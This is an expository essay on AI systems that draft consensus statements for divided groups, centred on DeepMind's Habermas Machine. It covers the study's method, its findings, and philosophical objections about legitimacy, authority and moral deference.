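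People may also object if they learn only after receiving advice that it came from a machine. Meincke and colleagues suggest letting people consider the arguments before learning the source, but acknowledge that this raises difficult questions about disclosure and manipulation.

The same order has fewer drawbacks for expert reviewers, who can agree to the procedure in advance. They could record a judgement of the answer, then learn the source and its record on similar problems, and revise the judgement if they have a reason. A reviewer who lowered a score only because the author was a machine would have to say so, while one who lowered it because the system often gets drug doses wrong would have a reason that others could check.

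## Machine-written statements for groups that disagree

An expert can check a drug dose against evidence about patients, but can't check in the same way whether the United Kingdom should lower its voting age to 16, because people disagree about what would make an answer good. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe an AI system from Google DeepMind that drafts statements for groups divided over such questions. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who discuss a question under ideal conditions will come to agree.

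### How the machine writes a statement

The machine works like a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Most groups had five people, who never spoke to one another. For each question they went through these steps:

1. Each person spent five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
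3. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and kept the winner. It repeated the process to give the group several statements.
5. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and the software used the same election method to pick the group's first statement.
6. Each participant wrote a private critique of that statement. The machine used the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants also ranked.
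7. The participants chose between the first statement and the best revised one.

The second model learned from rankings by earlier participants. For each person, it gives every statement a score *r*. The chance that the person prefers statement A to statement B is then

P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

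The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Suppose statement A supports a lower voting age, B opposes it and C suggests a trial in local elections. Two people rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. C wins because it beats both A and B by three votes to two, even though only one person ranks it first. If no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories by the narrowest victory in each. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote, which is useful because a language model may draft the same idea several times.

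### What the experiments found

The project had 5,734 participants from the UK, but only 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one person acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

This is a modest advantage over people who were not professional mediators, although they had some training and could earn a bonus. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

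The critiques seem to have helped. In three further experiments with 1,692 participants, between 64% and 68% preferred the revised statement to the first one. They might have preferred it just because they had put effort into the critiques, so the researchers gave another 245 participants some statements that used their critiques and others that ignored them. These participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

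Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group in the majority on a question minus the percentage in the minority. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The average rose by about eight points after people used the machine. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

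Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But agreement did rise after discussions in which the human mediator's statement won, so the increase may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

The researchers also estimated how much weight minority opinions had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

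In April and May 2023 the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Every group used the machine, so it is unknown how far their views would have changed after an ordinary discussion.

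### Later experiments and uses

Independent researchers do not seem to have repeated the study. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) reports that DeepMind had used the machine only in experiments and did not intend to use it publicly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) mentions early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to correct posts or add context to them.

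Experiments with other kinds of AI assistance have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), people dividing money among charities were about as satisfied and felt about as well heard with an AI facilitator as without one. But in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), where 414 participants discussed candidates in groups of three, a facilitator that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out information about the strongest candidate.

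People may also refuse to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this reluctance an "AI penalty". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of how information about AI affects participation. The study found that people were less willing to join AI-facilitated discussions, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Those people had not seen what the AI would write, and the experiments with source labels showed that this can matter a great deal.

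### Whether endorsement is enough

A group's statement should express what its members can accept together. If they have read it, were free to reject it and still accept it, their acceptance seems to be what makes it correct. A contract binds the people who sign it whether a lawyer or a computer drafted it. Anyone overruling the members would have to claim to know better than they do what they should accept. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, an article about AI in medicine, rejects this kind of paternalism and treats dialogue among the people affected as a legitimate way to decide.

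This argument is convincing for a private agreement between people who understand what they are signing. It is weaker for public policy, because the people who endorse a statement may not be the ones it affects. For example, the assembly discussed asylum but gave no say to people abroad who hoped to claim it.

Endorsement also cannot settle questions of fact. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment does not depend on what five people accept, and the machine does not check facts. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared human groups working on a logic puzzle with groups of simulated people. Agreement among the simulated people did not indicate whether they had the right answer.

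People may endorse a vague statement because it contains nothing to object to. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine trying to please a very large group might produce short, bland statements. This would be a specification gap, since people want to agree on something worth saying.

People may also endorse a statement because they misunderstand the machine. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that participants trusted the system because they thought it was objective. But its designers had to choose how to rank statements and train the models. Researchers could test this suspicion by explaining those choices to half the participants and comparing their ratings with the other half's.

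In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine misrepresents Habermas. On this reading, Habermas thought that people in a genuine discussion must be open to agreement, but he did not make agreement the goal, and he expected every outcome to remain open to challenge. Palomo Hernández also says the design does not allow a discussion to end without agreement. This seems overstated, because a statement can record the group's disagreements and participants can rate it low.

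The more serious criticism is that participants never answer one another. Habermas held that a rule is valid if everyone affected could agree to it as participants in a rational discussion. People who read a machine's summary in private and agree to it have not had that discussion. They cannot ask an opponent what she meant or hear her reply to their best argument.

### Being right and having authority

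Even if everyone in a group endorses a good statement, other people do not have to obey it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. A doctor who knows what her neighbour should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. Estlund thought that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. They could also reasonably disagree about whether a machine is an expert.

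Estlund held that democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. A machine with a good record could therefore improve a democratic procedure, but its record would not entitle it to replace the procedure.

John Danaher, another philosopher, warned in 2016 of a "threat of algocracy", in which algorithms increasingly make or shape public decisions. He accepted that these decisions might be better, but argued that they are legitimate only if people can also take part in them and understand them. Citizens who cannot follow how a system reached a decision will struggle to contest it.

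This objection applies to part of the Habermas Machine. Anyone can learn the Schulze method and recount the votes, but the votes in the simulated election are predictions by a neural network with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers. This matters little in a group of five, because the participants read and rank the statements themselves. In a group of 1,000, nobody could easily tell whether a statement reflected everyone's opinions or included some that nobody held. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less influence on the result.

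Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the machine's predictions about them. They also suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then across each group of ten tables, and finally across the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But if each stage followed its majority, a view held by only 216 people could win, with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six groups. A search for common ground should reduce this risk, but the organisers would still need to put the final statement to all 1,000 residents.

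Predicted agreement is a poor substitute for that vote. In Shao's comparison, the rate of full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points higher in simulated groups than in human ones, in analyses that corrected for differences in how people and AI systems took part.

### Moral beliefs taken on trust

Some philosophers think there is something wrong with taking a moral belief from someone else, even a reliable adviser. In 2009 Alison Hills gave the example of a woman whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a trustworthy friend told her so. She may even know that it is wrong, but she cannot explain why or work out what that implies about eggs or leather. Hills thought that understanding why something is right or wrong matters to acting well. Many mathematicians similarly wanted to understand why the four-colour theorem was true after a computer had helped to prove it.

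The Habermas Machine avoids some of this problem because participants write their own opinions first and its statements include reasons. But in about two thirds of the discussions, participants said the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They may have learned from the statement, or they may have adopted a well-written paragraph without thinking much about it. Asking them a week later to defend the view in their own words, or to apply it to a new case, would help show which had happened.

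AI can also help people think for themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them reflect without steering them towards a conclusion. Their later discussions scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of people who had reflected alone. They also reported a deeper understanding of opposing arguments.

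### Courts, doctors and mediators

Defenders of machine-written answers can reply that people already defer to others on questions they do not fully understand. Most citizens could not follow a complex tax judgment, yet they accept that it binds the parties. Patients follow medical advice on trust, and mediators meet with one side without the other present.

The comparison shows that Danaher's requirement cannot mean that every citizen must understand every decision, but not that a machine may take a judge's place. Judges have authority because a public process appointed them. They also give reasons, which lawyers can examine and higher courts can reject, and a legislature can change the law they apply. Doctors usually need the patient's consent, and a mediator's proposal does not bind the parties until they accept it. The comparison therefore supports trusting machines to draft and advise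 much more than it supports obeying them.

### Proposing, advising and deciding

How serious each objection is depends on what people ask the machine to do.

| Role | What the machine does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Drafts statements that people can change or reject | It affects which options people consider |
| Advising | Gives people information, questions or arguments | People may adopt beliefs that they do not understand |
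| Deciding | Produces a result that takes effect without their approval | It lacks authority, and people may be unable to follow or contest the result |

Estlund's objection does not apply to a proposal that people are free to reject. But whoever writes the proposals has some power over the result. If a council offers residents one machine-written plan for a park and says the park will close unless they accept it, the residents may approve a plan few of them like. Offering several statements, and letting residents add their own, would reduce this power.

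The worry about moral deference is most serious for advice, which works by changing what a person believes, and smaller when the machine comments on how people argue. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested how to word messages in divisive political conversations. Users could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and the assistant did not shift participants' policy positions.

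Estlund's and Danaher's objections apply fully when a machine decides. The worry about moral deference may matter less, since people can obey a machine's ruling while believing it is wrong, as they often do with a court's.

A machine can also go from helping people decide to deciding for them without anyone intending it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take more time than most people have. If nobody reads the outcome before it takes effect, the representatives have made the decision, even if their designers meant only to save people time.

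People can sometimes authorise an algorithm to decide. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how patients, doctors and others in the United States helped to redesign the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. It weighs ten variables, which participants could discuss and change before it came into use. The process took 20 years. A language model that ranked patients for reasons nobody could state would be much harder to authorise, because the public would not know what it was agreeing to.
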